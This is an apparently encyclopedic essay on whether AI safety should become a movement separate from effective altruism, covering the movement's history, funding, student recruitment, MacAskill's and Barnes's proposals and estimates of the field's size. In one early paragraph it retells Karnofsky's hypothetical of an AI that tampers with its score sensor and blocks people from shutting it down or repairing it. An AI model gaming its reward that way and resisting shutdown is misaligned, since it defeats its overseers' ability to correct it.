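# Whether AI Risk Should Be a Field Separate from Effective Altruism

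## How AI risk became a cause within effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. AI safety is the technical, policy and advocacy work that aims to reduce that risk. Much of the early money for AI safety, and many of its early people, came through EA, and since 2023 people in both have argued over whether the two should separate. That argument is hard to understand without the history, because AI safety entered EA differently from the movement's other causes.

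### How effective altruists choose causes

Effective altruism grew out of an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that a passer-by should ruin his clothes to save a drowning child, and Singer saw no reason why the duty should weaken when the child is in another country. An October 2026 explainer by the news agency AFP, carried by The Standard, traces the movement's history from Singer's argument. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Press kit*. The Centre (CEA) and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service, began in the same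 year. Organisations cannot formally affiliate with the movement, and CEA keeps no register of those that see themselves as part of it.

A cause area is a problem on which effective altruists concentrate their effort, such as global health or farmed animals. They compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale, or importance, is how much harm the problem does or could do. Tractability is how far extra effort would reduce it. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives for its size. It is the least intuitive test because it depends on what would have happened anyway. If ten research teams are already chasing a result, one more adds little, since another team would probably have found it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of donors' work on AI risk, describe this counterfactual reasoning as core to the movement's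 culture.

In principle, these tests give no cause a permanent place. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Core EA principles* says that CEA's staff promote principles over conclusions, partly because their best guess about which actions help most may change. Effective altruists use the term "cause neutrality" for choosing problems by expected benefit, without prior attachment to any of them. In practice, the main causes have been fairly stable. CEA lists them as global health and development, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI safety, and reports that global health and development received more than 60% of grant money from EA-associated organisations between 2012 and 2023.

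### Why some people expect a catastrophe

AI safety got onto that list through an argument that Karnofsky set out in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. By then he ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and he put the chance of its arriving within twenty years at 10% or more. He expected the results to be mostly good, but he saw risks from both misuse and accidents. A terrorist group or an authoritarian government might use AI to speed up the development of some other, enormously powerful technology. An AI system could also do damage itself without anyone intending harm.

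An accident could arise because engineers train some AI systems by giving them a number to maximise. In Karnofsky's example, a system that learns to play Atari games picks whatever controller moves raise the score. A far more capable system, free to act outside the game, could instead tamper with the sensor that reports its score, fix the reading at the maximum, and then stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would formally solve the problem the programmers wrote down, but not the one they had in mind. Testing might well miss the trick, since only a sophisticated system would find it. Effective Altruism Concepts notes in *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* that the danger does not depend on consciousness or ill will. Researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of getting a system's goals to match human intentions.

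Karnofsky's rough impression was that the overall probability of a global accident was not high, because he expected people to take precautions, and he called much of his own reasoning highly debatable. His argument rested on expected value, by which a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a near-certain loss of modest size. Critics dispute this step. The Economist, in a 2026 leader that Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, objected that nobody can accurately weigh sums involving billions of people and an unknown future, and that extinction is so bad that in crude arithmetic even a tiny chance of it swamps the needs of people alive now. That seems a fair objection when the probabilities are very small, but it has less force against someone who thinks the risk is several per cent within a lifetime.

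On the other two tests, Karnofsky found the cause highly neglected, with only a few organisations working on it. Tractability was his biggest reservation, since work on a technology decades away could easily be futile. He also used the tests to compare different harms from AI. He thought job losses and inequality would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other people's attention, so Open Philanthropy was less likely to focus on them. Effective altruists therefore focused on AI's catastrophic harms, and this choice later set them apart from other people who study AI's effects on society.

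### How the concern entered the movement

Concern about AI risk is older than effective altruism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to *Contesting AI Safety* in Tech Policy Press. Organised work began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff, it first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that beats humans at any cognitive task). MIRI turned to countering the dangers only in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to humanity's survival. He exchanged ideas with people around MIRI on mailing lists for more than a decade.

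A community of "rationalists" who wanted to reason better grew around Yudkowsky, meeting first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. They valued calculation and had a high tolerance for strange conclusions. Effective altruists shared both traits, and the two groups came to overlap heavily in members and ideas.

Karnofsky's change of mind shows how AI risk entered effective altruism, and it mattered more than most people's because he went on to direct the money. He describes it in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He met members of this community in 2007, the year he started GiveWell, and found the subject fascinating. He did not fund it because MIRI had almost no endorsements from people with relevant expertise, and he assumed that the experts had good counterarguments they were not bothering to make. In 2012 he published a long critique, which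 argued among other things that future AI might be a tool that people use rather than an agent pursuing its own goals.

Karnofsky then looked for the experts' counterarguments but could not find them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he expected researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was an alignment problem, and the published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that no academic field was the home of expertise on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) added that the attention to the issue was due "significantly (though not exclusively)"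 to effective altruists.

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit working on risks from advanced technology, and Open Philanthropy helped fund the institute's research grants. The next year Karnofsky made AI risk a major priority. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field about $330 million, by Campos and Schiff's count, and had become its main grantmaker. The money paid for conferences and for training young researchers, and it kept MIRI and Bostrom's institute running. People still disagree about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress and so raised the risk. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave safety-minded people a say in how the laboratory worked.

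Effective altruists were also drawn towards AI by longtermism, the view that people not yet born count morally and that protecting the long-run future should therefore be a priority. If trillions of people might live in the future, preventing extinction looks more valuable than almost anything else. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) introduced the idea to general readers. CEA insists that longtermism is not the same as effective altruism and that many effective altruists reject it. Nor does worrying about AI require longtermism, because Karnofsky's 2016 case relied heavily on a twenty-year period that most of his readers could expect to live through.

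The other was career advice. *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023), a critical study of the field, describes a typical route. Someone reads *Superintelligence*, finds people discussing it on the Effective Altruism Forum or a similar site, then uses 80,000 Hours to look for a job in AI safety, perhaps at OpenAI.

By 2022 the movement also had a celebrity donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He said he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and he was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. FTX collapsed that year, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Effective altruism had grown steadily until the collapse, which badly damaged it, AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).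 People working on AI risk now had a practical reason to ask how closely they wanted to be associated with the movement. The year after FTX collapsed, MacAskill proposed that AI safety might need a movement of its own.

### A cause that had no movement of its own

Effective altruists arrived late to global health and animal welfare, which already had professions, charities and public support. The World Health Organization dates from 1948, and people have campaigned for animals since at least the 1820s. Effective altruists brought donors and a habit of comparing results. If effective altruism vanished, malaria charities would lose a good deal of money, but the World Health Organization, health ministries and aid agencies would carry on.

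Biosecurity is an intermediate case. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 2016, but the university centre already existed and had its own expertise.

In 2016, Karnofsky found only a few organisations focused on reducing the risks from AI, most of them connected to the effective altruism community. Campos and Schiff write that the community came to AI risk before most of the institutions that later dealt with it, including universities. Its funders had to back people without the usual signs of merit, because there were no degrees in the subject and no track records to check. So they paid for online courses, discussion forums and training programmes, and the resulting research often skipped formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* credits this separate ecosystem with avoiding academia's drawbacks, but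 suggests that it also lost some of academia's strengths.

CEA credits EA money and organising with helping to establish or significantly support groups including the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CEA has an interest in saying so, but Campos and Schiff describe the funding in much the same way, and Ahmed, who is critical of the movement, describes the same communities.

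The later debate depends on a difference between malaria work and AI safety. An effective altruist who leaves malaria work hardly affects that field, whereas AI safety has relied on effective altruism and the rationalist community for recruits, places to meet and much of its funding. A split would require other people to supply these things, or would have to wait until they already did.

Effective altruists share credit for building the field with rationalists and machine learning researchers. MIRI was working on AI risk six years before effective altruism had a name, so the rationalists have at least as good a claim to the founding ideas. Some of the technical agenda came from within machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and other researchers, did much to make the subject respectable in academic computer science. But Amodei and Christiano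 were also close to Karnofsky's way of thinking, so these influences are hard to separate.

AI ethics has a stronger claim to origins outside effective altruism. It grew out of older work on the ethics of computing and engineering, and its researchers study bias, discrimination, accountability and the concentration of power. Governments took it up early, and it became a field without help from effective altruism. Computer security also has its own long history, and Ahmed found that AI safety funders support research on cybersecurity, privacy and algorithmic bias.

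Researchers dispute where AI safety ends and these neighbouring fields begin. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It concedes that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. On the broad definition, much of AI safety never belonged to effective altruism, and the claim that effective altruists built the field is plausible only for the part concerned with catastrophe.

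### Who holds the concern in late 2026

Even that part has spread well beyond its founders. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left Google and cited his growing fears about AI. The heads of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, half a dozen public bodies have since begun to fund safety research, in countries including Britain, Canada and Australia.

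In September 2026 Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both issued public warnings about AI. President Trump rejected an international slowdown, and his officials attacked effective altruism by name. The public seems to have been moving the other way. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Few of them probably got the idea from effective altruism, since the movement's largest conference draws only about 1,500 people.

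Effective altruists disagree about AI risk more than their reputation suggests. Olvera (2026) points out in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many of them, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe that AI will kill everyone. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

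The number of people now worried about AI who have no tie to effective altruism depends on what counts as a tie. By 2023, Ahmed had noticed that a growing number of newcomers had no affiliation with the movement's ideas, though they still passed through institutions those ideas had shaped. Amodei says he is not an effective altruist, but his former roommate Karnofsky is married to his sister and works at Anthropic.

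## The argument for a separate movement and the replies

### A resignation at Columbia

MacAskill made his proposal in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, an August 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Dave Banerjee. Banerjee was explaining why he had resigned as president of Columbia University's effective altruism group. His main complaint was that student groups led their members to AI safety without getting them to compare it seriously with other causes.

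Three months after he joined the group, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat. Almost everyone he spoke to at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue and had no time to read up, so he went home believing it. Other members approved, and no one expected him to give reasons until he began to have doubts.

As president, Banerjee did much the same to others. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants which problem was the most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had any background in AI. Banerjee urged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses and did not follow up with the other three.

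Over time, choices like this change who belongs to a group. The course began with charities and animals, then moved on to extinction, longtermism and AI. Students who liked the later weeks tended to stay, while those who preferred the earlier ones might decide they didn't belong. Banerjee accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem, but he distrusted how students came to believe this.

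His evidence came mostly from one university, and he suspected that he was overrating the influence of the people who led the discussions. Commenters added that two students out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and that students aren't expected to have a degree in climate science before they worry about the climate. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada, whose group runs practical projects and has no introductory course, had not seen the problem there. But another former organiser described an almost identical experience. The head of CEA's university groups team wrote that her team worried about this too, and that its most common reason for declining to support a group was roughly that the organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. So the problem was not limited to Columbia, but nobody in the discussion could say how widespread it was.

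### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill replied that he had also felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially prone to this, because an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought a question through. His best guess at a remedy was that AI safety should have a movement of its own. The argument has five premises:

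1. AI safety is now big enough, and gets enough attention, to have its own movement.
2. Global health, farm animal welfare and, to some extent, pandemic preparedness had movements independent of effective altruism. AI safety overlaps much more with effective altruism and the rationalist community because it grew up there.
3. If AI safety had its own infrastructure (the groups, courses, conferences and grant programmes that keep a movement going), effective altruism would have more room for its general question, how to do the most good, and for a range of answers.
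4. On the present course, AI safety will end up "eating EA".
5. That would be a major loss. The general question keeps its value if AI progress slows, if AI risk gets so much attention that it is no longer neglected, or if the case for AI safety proves wrong in important ways. There are also other ways to do good.

The premise about size shows only that a separate movement is possible, since a big cause can also stay inside a bigger movement. The comparison with other causes makes separation look normal, but it does not show that global health is better off with its own movement. One commenter doubted that global health is a movement at all, since most of the work does not depend on one. MacAskill's actual reasons are in the last three premises, which all concern the health of effective altruism, and he did not claim that AI safety would do better by itself.

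He also did not propose ending cooperation. In the same comment he said he was very worried about the next five to ten years of AI and wanted significantly more resources to go into AI safety.

Some readers doubted that there was a problem. One argued that if AI safety is the cause where people can do by far the most good, it ought to dominate, and treating it like any other cause would be a big mistake. MacAskill's fifth premise is a partial answer. A movement that keeps comparing causes gives some protection against having picked the wrong one, but its members give up whatever they could have done for AI safety in the meantime. The first of his conditions for this protection to prove useful has not yet been met. Two years later, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that AI had advanced much faster than most people expected.

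The movement could also get the same protection without a split. A commenter who shared the fear of AI safety "eating" the movement wanted to keep AI safety inside it and teach the basics better. The commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose intensive workshops make participants unusually open to new ideas. Many of the staff were convinced that humanity faced a serious risk of extinction, but they taught ways of thinking at the workshops and never taught a conclusion about AI.

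That is a good example of restraint, but it doesn't change the incentives. A donor who cares about malaria can pay people outside effective altruism to hand out bed nets, but a donor who cares about AI needs people who understand the problem well enough to decide for themselves what to do. Several people pointed out under Banerjee's post that this makes recruiting worth more to the second donor. A movement shaped by its funding will therefore fill with people interested in AI, whether or not AI is the best cause.

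Funding for building the effective altruism movement did lean towards longtermism. Open Philanthropy's longtermist team supplied about 90% of what the organisation spent on it, according to *There are important downsides to the “cause-first” approach*, even though less than half of Open Philanthropy's grants went to longtermist causes, according to a remark of Karnofsky's that a commenter relayed. Open Philanthropy also advertised $45,000 to $80,000 a year for undergraduates who organised groups in the United States, scaled down for part-time work. One commenter feared that organisers who expected better funding for promoting AI safety would gradually come to believe in it. These incentives make MacAskill's fourth premise plausible. They also explain how a movement could give most of its money to other causes and still recruit mainly for AI.

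### What AI safety might gain

Other people wanted a separation for the sake of AI safety. They thought the field would reach more people if newcomers did not have to join effective altruism first.

*AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023) makes this case from experience ("CB" stands for community building). Its author had run Stanford's effective altruism group and then helped set up an AI safety group at MIT. The AI safety programmes there drew about five times as many applications as the effective altruism ones, and graduate students and professors were more willing to take part. A group with a technical subject attracts people who know that subject. But the author also thought that many, and perhaps most, of the people working full-time on extinction risk from AI were not motivated mainly by impartial concern for everyone, including future generations. People can want to prevent an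 AI catastrophe because they fear dying in one, whatever their moral philosophy.

The same author had doubts, partly because the AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know whether their members would do useful work. Many of the people the author expected to achieve the most had joined effective altruism before moving to AI, and would not have joined an AI safety group at the start. The author also feared that writing and recruitment by people worried about alignment had helped speed up AI development and might continue to.

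Academics' suspicion may extend beyond effective altruism. Transformer reports that until recently most academics dismissed researchers who worked on existential risk from AI as a fringe. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Her remark applies to the whole community, including rationalists, so dropping the effective altruism label might not reduce the suspicion much.

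In 2023 Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of CEA asked 54 AI safety experts how AI safety and effective altruism should relate, and 19 replied. A majority agreed that most organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. A majority also thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improved people's work on AI safety by encouraging them to reason well and set sensible priorities. Respondents complained about the movement's reputation for cultishness and its tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

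The two majority views are compatible, since someone can keep the ideas and drop the label. The sample was small, though, and consisted of people CEA's staff knew. Justen and colleagues warned that they were less likely to know experts who thought effective altruism made the work worse. The respondents were therefore likely to be friendly to the movement, which makes their view that the brand should go the more striking of the two.

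The argument from reach supports a different remedy from MacAskill's. If the aim is to attract more people, a new name might be enough, and the same organisers could run the same events with the same donors' money. But those organisers would still be spending their time on AI, so effective altruism would gain little room for other work. MacAskill's aim requires AI safety to have its own groups and conferences, whatever they are called.

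People can also want AI safety to be independent of effective altruism without wanting it to become a movement. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. One commenter on Banerjee's post thought that having no movement would be a straightforward way to guard against groupthink. A field needs practitioners, institutions, methods, training and funding. It can have all of these without rallies or a mass membership, and much of the case for separating it from effective altruism would still apply.

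### Barnes's proposal

In September 2023, Tom Barnes built on MacAskill's suggestion in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, offering what he called rough speculation about how each side might develop. He wrote that until about 2022, AI safety had a different relationship to effective altruism than global health and animal welfare did, and that it had since grown a great deal. He wanted AI safety and effective altruism to "grow into new fields rather than into eachother". AI safety would expand among people who work on AI and machine learning, while effective altruism would expand into other causes and maintain a movement devoted to its general question. Ideally, AI safety would become what animal welfare and global health already were, a field in which effective altruists are heavily involved but which does not depend on them.

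Barnes thus specified a field for AI safety to join, machine learning, which MacAskill had not done. Machine learning already has university departments, journals, conferences and a very large workforce. If safety became a normal part of that discipline, it would not need to build a complete substitute for effective altruism's infrastructure.

The reply that best captured his idea compared effective altruism to a university. People come to learn how they might do the most good, then leave to do it. A university hasn't failed when its students graduate, and new students arrive every year. On this view, AI safety would naturally form its own institutions, and the people who stayed in effective altruism would teach newcomers and look for the next neglected problem.

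The comparison with a university leaves out two differences. Universities do not usually have to found and fund the employers their graduates go to, as effective altruists did for much of AI safety. Universities also keep their professors, whereas if everyone who finds a good answer leaves effective altruism, beginners can learn only from other beginners. By 2025 MacAskill was complaining that many of effective altruism's most experienced thinkers had stopped taking part in its public debates, and he wanted people to "harangue" them into coming back.

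Some of the replies to Barnes suggested that the wrong people were leaving. One commenter had met global health specialists at conferences who were no longer sure that effective altruism was for them. They had plenty of other places to go, since by this commenter's estimate effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion of development assistance for health from all sources. Another commenter had asked the organisers of a conference in Boston whether it was worth attending. They expected about 10% of attendees to be focused on global health, which was enough for him, but he would have hesitated at 5%. These anecdotes cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that AI safety could come to dominate the movement without anyone deciding that it should, because people who can pursue their causes elsewhere would leave.

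Another commenter thought AI safety was no longer neglected, since major governments had taken an interest and people from many disciplines were joining in. He added that many AI safety people within effective altruism did not accept cause neutrality and were worried about a near-term threat. He was glad they were working on it but did not think that alone made it a priority for the movement. However, someone who expects a catastrophe could see government spending rise tenfold and still think it far too small. The effective altruists most worried about AI are therefore likely to be the last to agree that others can take over the work.

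### Objections and answers

The most personal objection came from a commenter on Banerjee's post who had come to AI safety through effective altruism's principles and argued that it would be wrong to push such people's work and organising outside the movement. But a separate movement does not have to expel anyone, since people can belong to both, as a doctor who works on malaria can belong to both public health and effective altruism. The supporters of separation had in mind additional conferences, student groups and local meetings, and they expected many AI safety people to keep attending effective altruism's events.

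The objector welcomed AI safety organising by people who had no interest in effective altruism. But it seemed backwards to the objector for effective altruists to spend their own money and time on such organising when they had too little of both to build their general movement.

This objection about money is harder to answer. As long as donors fund effective altruism groups partly because they produce AI safety researchers, specialised groups that produce more of them will be a better use of the same money. Separation might free effective altruism, as MacAskill wanted, but leave it with less money. He would need donors who value the general question for its own sake, and he did not say in his comment who they would be. One possible answer from the same discussion is that general groups could recruit future donors to global health, where money is scarcer than talent, though the groups would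 have to raise more than they cost.

The same objector thought effective altruists should take pride in having worried about AI early, because it was evidence that their principles and methods work. It is some evidence, but the rationalists worried even earlier, and worrying early is not the same as doing much about the problem. Effective altruists would keep whatever credit they deserve for their foresight after a separation, just as a university can still boast about its graduates. Problems arise if people in AI safety deny the connection. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025), it is reasonable for them not to advertise their intellectual origins, but some have gone on to disparage effective altruism. Outsiders who know the history will then think less of the related parts of AI safety as well.

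A split might make both sides more narrow-minded. Banerjee had complained that students heard too few points of view, and a commenter feared that separate conferences would make this worse, since people with different causes at least met at shared ones. Within effective altruism, a split could either narrow or widen the range of views. The movement would lose some contact with AI specialists, but people who preferred other causes would no longer be such a minority.

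AI safety has more to lose here. A student who joins a group devoted to one cause may never seriously consider another. In the discussion of *Community vs network*, a participant warned that people commit too early to causes that suit their self-image or that they know from films. *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, though enthusiastic, concedes that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful, truth-seeking habits, and that emphasizing them felt slightly unnatural there.

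On the other hand, recruiting more widely brings in more points of view. *Why EA community building* suggests that work on the most pressing problems could go better if effective altruists were a large faction but not an overwhelming majority, because they tend to trust one another too readily and discount outside ideas. A separate AI safety field could thus have more varied opinions about AI but less disagreement about whether to work on it at all.

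Some people fear that a separate AI safety field would also lose moral breadth. *Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put questions from a survey of the movement's leaders to ordinary members. One commenter agreed in principle that most AI safety outreach should leave out effective altruism, because the case for safe AI appeals to more people. But the commenter worried that a field built this way would focus on human survival and overlook the possible suffering of digital minds, or futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. That worry is reasonable for a coalition united by fear of extinction. It is a reason to include some effective altruists in the field, though not necessarily to keep the field within the movement.

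The last objection is that AI will affect effective altruism's other causes, so it makes little sense to move AI into a separate field. One of Barnes's readers wanted more overlap for this reason. Researchers usually discuss aligning AI with human interests, and people who have worked on animal welfare could ask what it would mean to include other sentient species. Those who want to build AI as fast as possible often claim that the world needs it soon to end poverty and extend life, and people who know global development could test that claim.

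Shared subjects do not require shared institutions, though, since a separate community can evidently think well about AI. In a comment on Banerjee's post, a volunteer for Impactful Animal Advocacy, a community for people who work on animal welfare, praised the group for taking AI seriously and trying to prepare for its effects on animals.

MacAskill has since made the overlap central to his view. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* treats AI safety as a field that already has its own institutions. Some people in AI safety regarded effective altruism as a movement that had done its job, but MacAskill thought it would be a great loss if effective altruism came to be seen as little more than a "bootloader" for AI safety, a term for the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing more to do.

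He argued that AI is better understood as a set of predictions about the world than as a single cause, because those predictions have consequences for almost every cause. He concluded that effective altruists should take up questions that AI safety tends to leave out, such as the welfare of AI systems, their effects on public debate and the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power. He suggested that about half of the movement's online public debate might concern the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence. He also wanted universities to have both kinds of student group where possible, with some shared events.

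This is consistent with what he wrote in 2023, in that effective altruists would still ask what most needs doing. But he complained then that "AI" was becoming the movement's one common answer, and a movement that devoted half its public debate to AI could end up in the same position. MacAskill's defence is that the world has changed and people who follow principles should change their priorities with it.

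He also reported an argument others had made to him, that effective altruists tend to achieve far more in AI safety than other people do. He listed prominent researchers with links to the movement but said that many of the best examples were too sensitive to publish. A list of successful effective altruists cannot establish this claim without a comparison with other researchers, particularly in a field that effective altruists entered first.

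Effective altruism has not declined as AI safety has matured. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with MacAskill recorded in February 2026, said the movement was growing by about 20% a year and that donations to effective charities had risen by 40–50% in the past year, to about $1.8 billion.

### Name, infrastructure and money

The first commenter to reply to MacAskill asked what a separate movement would look like in practice. People have meant at least three things by "separation", and AI safety could have one without the others.

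The easiest way to separate is in name. An AI safety group can stop describing itself as part of effective altruism, or never start. It can do this quickly, with the same staff and donors, and this may be enough to address the argument from reach.

Separating infrastructure means giving AI safety its own student groups, courses, conferences, forums, careers advice and grant programmes. MacAskill asked for this in 2023. That year Michel Justen summarised survey answers from 36 members of the effective altruism movement, several of whom proposed separate infrastructure, including an AI safety counterpart to CEA. The survey had few respondents and little publicity, so it is a better guide to which ideas were circulating than to how popular they were.

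Financial separation would mean that AI safety could cover its costs without donors who came to it through effective altruism. Neither MacAskill nor Barnes asked for that. Open Philanthropy could have funded fully independent AI safety groups for decades, but they would have remained vulnerable to one grantmaker changing its mind. Conversely, a university laboratory could run on government grants and still find all its researchers through effective altruism's courses.

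How much would be lost in a separation depends on how far it has already happened. One test is to ask whether each part of the field would continue if CEA, its conferences, the Forum, the student groups and the movement's own grant programmes all closed tomorrow, while everyone involved kept their jobs, savings and opinions. Global health would carry on, for the reasons given earlier. In AI safety the answer may vary from one part to another, and the effects may take time to show. A safety researcher at an AI company would go to work the next morning, but if the company had relied on student groups for its recruits, it might have fewer of them in three or four years.

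A part of the field that could survive without effective altruism might still do better work with effective altruists around, as most of the experts whom Justen and colleagues surveyed believed. Its ability to survive alone therefore does not settle whether it should separate. Funding is harder to judge because it is unclear whether Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, counts as one of effective altruism's institutions. If the rest of the movement closed down, Coefficient Giving's donors would still have their fortune and could keep paying for AI safety.

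## How many people and organisations work on AI safety

MacAskill's first premise was that AI safety had become big enough for its own movement, but he gave no figure for its size. The most detailed public estimates come from one author, who estimated that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. An FTE is one person's full-time work or the equivalent in part-time work. The field has clearly grown, but both totals are less precise than they appear.

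### How the count works

The author looked for organisations using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that uses an AI model to gather information online. The author then visited each organisation's website and estimated how many of its people worked on safety. Staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research informed these estimates, but the final figure for each organisation was an "intuitive guess".

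The results are a technical list of 70 entries, including university research groups, safety teams at AI companies and independent laboratories, and a non-technical list of 45 entries covering policy, governance and advocacy. Six organisations, including OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, appear on both lists, and one appears twice on the technical list, so the 115 entries represent 108 organisations. The author put the active technical staff at 620 full-time equivalents and the non-technical staff at 489, then rounded these to 600 and 500. Another version of the count has 604 and 500.

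In the same analysis, which covered 2010 to 2025, an exponential curve fitted the technical list best, with organisations growing 24% a year and FTEs 21% a year. At that rate, technical staff would double in a little over three and a half years. A straight line fitted the non-technical list well, although growth sped up around 2023.

Nobody had recorded how many people worked at each organisation in earlier years, so the author assumed each had always been as big as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff on the 2025 list, so the curve includes 30 in 2010, the year the company began. The method gave about 50 people for 2015, but someone who was around the field at the time remembered 30 at most, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Overcounting the early years makes later growth look slower than it was.

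### Why the growth rates disagree

The two counts, 400 and 1,100 three years later, imply growth of about 40% a year, nearly twice the fitted rate of 21%.

The two rates differ partly because the 21% covers only technical staff over fifteen years, while the 40% covers all staff over the last three. Over those three years, technical staff doubled, growing 26% a year. Non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, which raised the overall rate.

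The two counts also rest on different lists. The 2025 list gives the year each organisation began, so the last two columns of this table show totals for those that already existed in 2022, which can be compared with the count made at the time. These totals are calculated from the published list and use its assumption that organisations never change size.

| | 2022 count | 2025 count | Growth a year | 2025 list, traced back to 2022 | Growth a year on that basis |
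|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 406 | 15% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | 294 | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 700 | 17% |

Organisations that existed in 2022 thus account for about 700 FTEs on the later list, compared with 400 in the 2022 count. Some of the extra 300 are people those organisations have hired since. Others were already working in 2022 at organisations that the count missed or left out. The rate is 40% if all 300 are new and 17% if none are, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

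The non-technical figure also rose because the author counted more kinds of work. In 2022 the author defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk and excluded problems such as biased algorithms. Even with this narrower definition, one critic thought an early version of the list should have shown about 55 non-technical researchers, not 93. The 2025 list gives 15 FTEs each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which are better known for studying AI's present effects on society. The fivefold increase may therefore considerably overstate the growth in work on catastrophic risk.

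The technical figure may be too low. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs by 2025, but the author found 620. A reader noticed that the later count also raised the estimates for past years, with the 2016 estimate going from fewer than 50 technical researchers to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if the author keeps discovering people who had been there for years, the present figure might need to rise by 50–100%. The author replied that the change in method explained part of the revision, since the 2022 model had assumed that each organisation grew gradually from the year it started. That is a reasonable explanation for the 2016 revision, but it doesn't show how many people the 2025 list missed.

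### Mistakes and missing people

People who work at the listed organisations found some of the figures too low and others too high. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley, 10 technical FTEs, but one of its members put the number at about 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought its figure of 25 was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. Apart Research, which runs research programmes and short competitions, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The author promised to remove the duplicate. Removing either row lowers the total by less than 4%.

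These mistakes are small and partly cancel out. A more serious problem is that the count includes only staff at organisations that say they work on AI safety. The Berkeley researcher pointed out that many academics do safety research without calling it that or belonging to such an organisation. A computer scientist who spends half the week testing language models and the other half trying to make them more honest should count as half an FTE, but is left out.

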